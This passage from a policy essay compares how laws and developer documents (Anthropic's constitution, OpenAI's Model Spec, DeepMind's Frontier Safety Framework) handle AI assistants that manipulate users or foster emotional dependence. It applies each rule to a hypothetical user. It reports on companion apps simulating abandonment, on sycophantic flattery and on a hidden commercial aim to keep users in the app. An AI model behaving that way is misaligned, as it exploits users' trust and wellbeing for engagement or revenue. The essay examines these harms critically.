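Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which both take effect on 1 January 2027, limit reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment when the user is a minor. From that date, a companion app that begs a 16-year-old in Seattle not to leave will have a legal problem that it wouldn't have with an adult. Just Security found no American statute that protects adults from induced dependence as China's measures do, and argues that there should be a federal one. It concedes that the same use can be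 a harmless comfort for one person and a dependency for another. This is a serious difficulty for a law that applies to adults, since some of the users it restricts may have made a sensible choice.

### What developers tell their models

Companies' own documents come closer to the philosophical accounts of manipulation than the laws do. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and never to exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

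Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and relying on Claude for that is fine. Claude may also give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This instruction is useful because it applies even if the person would approve of relying on Claude alone.

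OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis. The Model Spec also forbids sycophancy and the pursuit of revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, to discourage behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore judges influence by the means used and the reliance that results, and gives the user's approval less weight than Anthropic does.

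Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets out when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Since September 2025 it has included a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Because the threshold is based on harm, mainly from people who misuse the model, an assistant could lower a billion users' standards for advice without coming close to it. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked in its own framework in April 2025 and left the subject to the Model Spec and its usage policies.

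There is little published evidence that companies follow these rules. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. It also reported that an update had cut undesirable responses in such conversations by about 80%. OpenAI itself defined attachment and set the standard for a good response. Anthropic publishes sycophancy tests for new models and contributed to the study of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold.

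None of these figures comes from following the same people over months. The closest study is the 28-day trial by Shi and colleagues, which found a shift away from human confidants. The Model Spec's section on real-world ties seems meant to prevent that shift, and repeating the trial on newer models would show whether it does.

A written rule can also fail if nobody tests for it. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update. These documents mostly govern what a model says, not which version the company releases, so an assistant that obeys every instruction may still have been chosen because people found it hardest to stop using.

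### The six-month example under each rule

The table uses three earlier versions of the example: mere convenience, unplanned flattery, and a secret instruction to keep personal questions in the app. She is an adult in all three, and each company's document is applied as if the assistant belonged to that company.

| Rule | Main test | Mere convenience | Flattery | Hidden commercial aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
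| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | Means, a distorted decision and significant harm | No breach | Probably none, because the harm is too small | Breach only if significant harm is likely |
| China's measures, if they cover the assistant | Dependence, manipulation and the provider's goals | Probably no breach | Possible breach, if it makes her dependent and damages the friendship | Probable breach of the rule on goals |
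| California, SB 243 | Disclosure and protection from self-harm | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Anthropic's constitution | Means and reflective endorsement | Possible breach, if it shows no concern for her other support | Breach | Breach |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Means and reliance | Probably no breach | Breach | Breach |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Capacity for severe harm | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

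Flattery clearly breaches only companies' own rules, which they can revise and which no regulator directly enforces. The hidden aim should worry a developer more, because an investigator could find the instruction the developer gave. Even then, EU regulators would need evidence of significant harm, and Chinese regulators would first have to decide that an email assistant had become a companion.

Almost none of the rules cover influence that comes from mere convenience, and for the most part they shouldn't. A law that punished a developer because a customer had grown used to an accurate and available product would be hard to defend. The more promising rules for this case require the provider to tell the user something. China's two-hour reminder wouldn't help, because the woman's ten minutes at midnight would never trigger it. Its warning about excessive dependence might, but the measures don't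 specify how a provider should recognise dependence, and the prescribed warning is that the content comes from AI, which she already knows. She would learn more if the provider told her in May that most of her questions were now personal and asked whether she wanted that, but no rule in the table clearly requires this.
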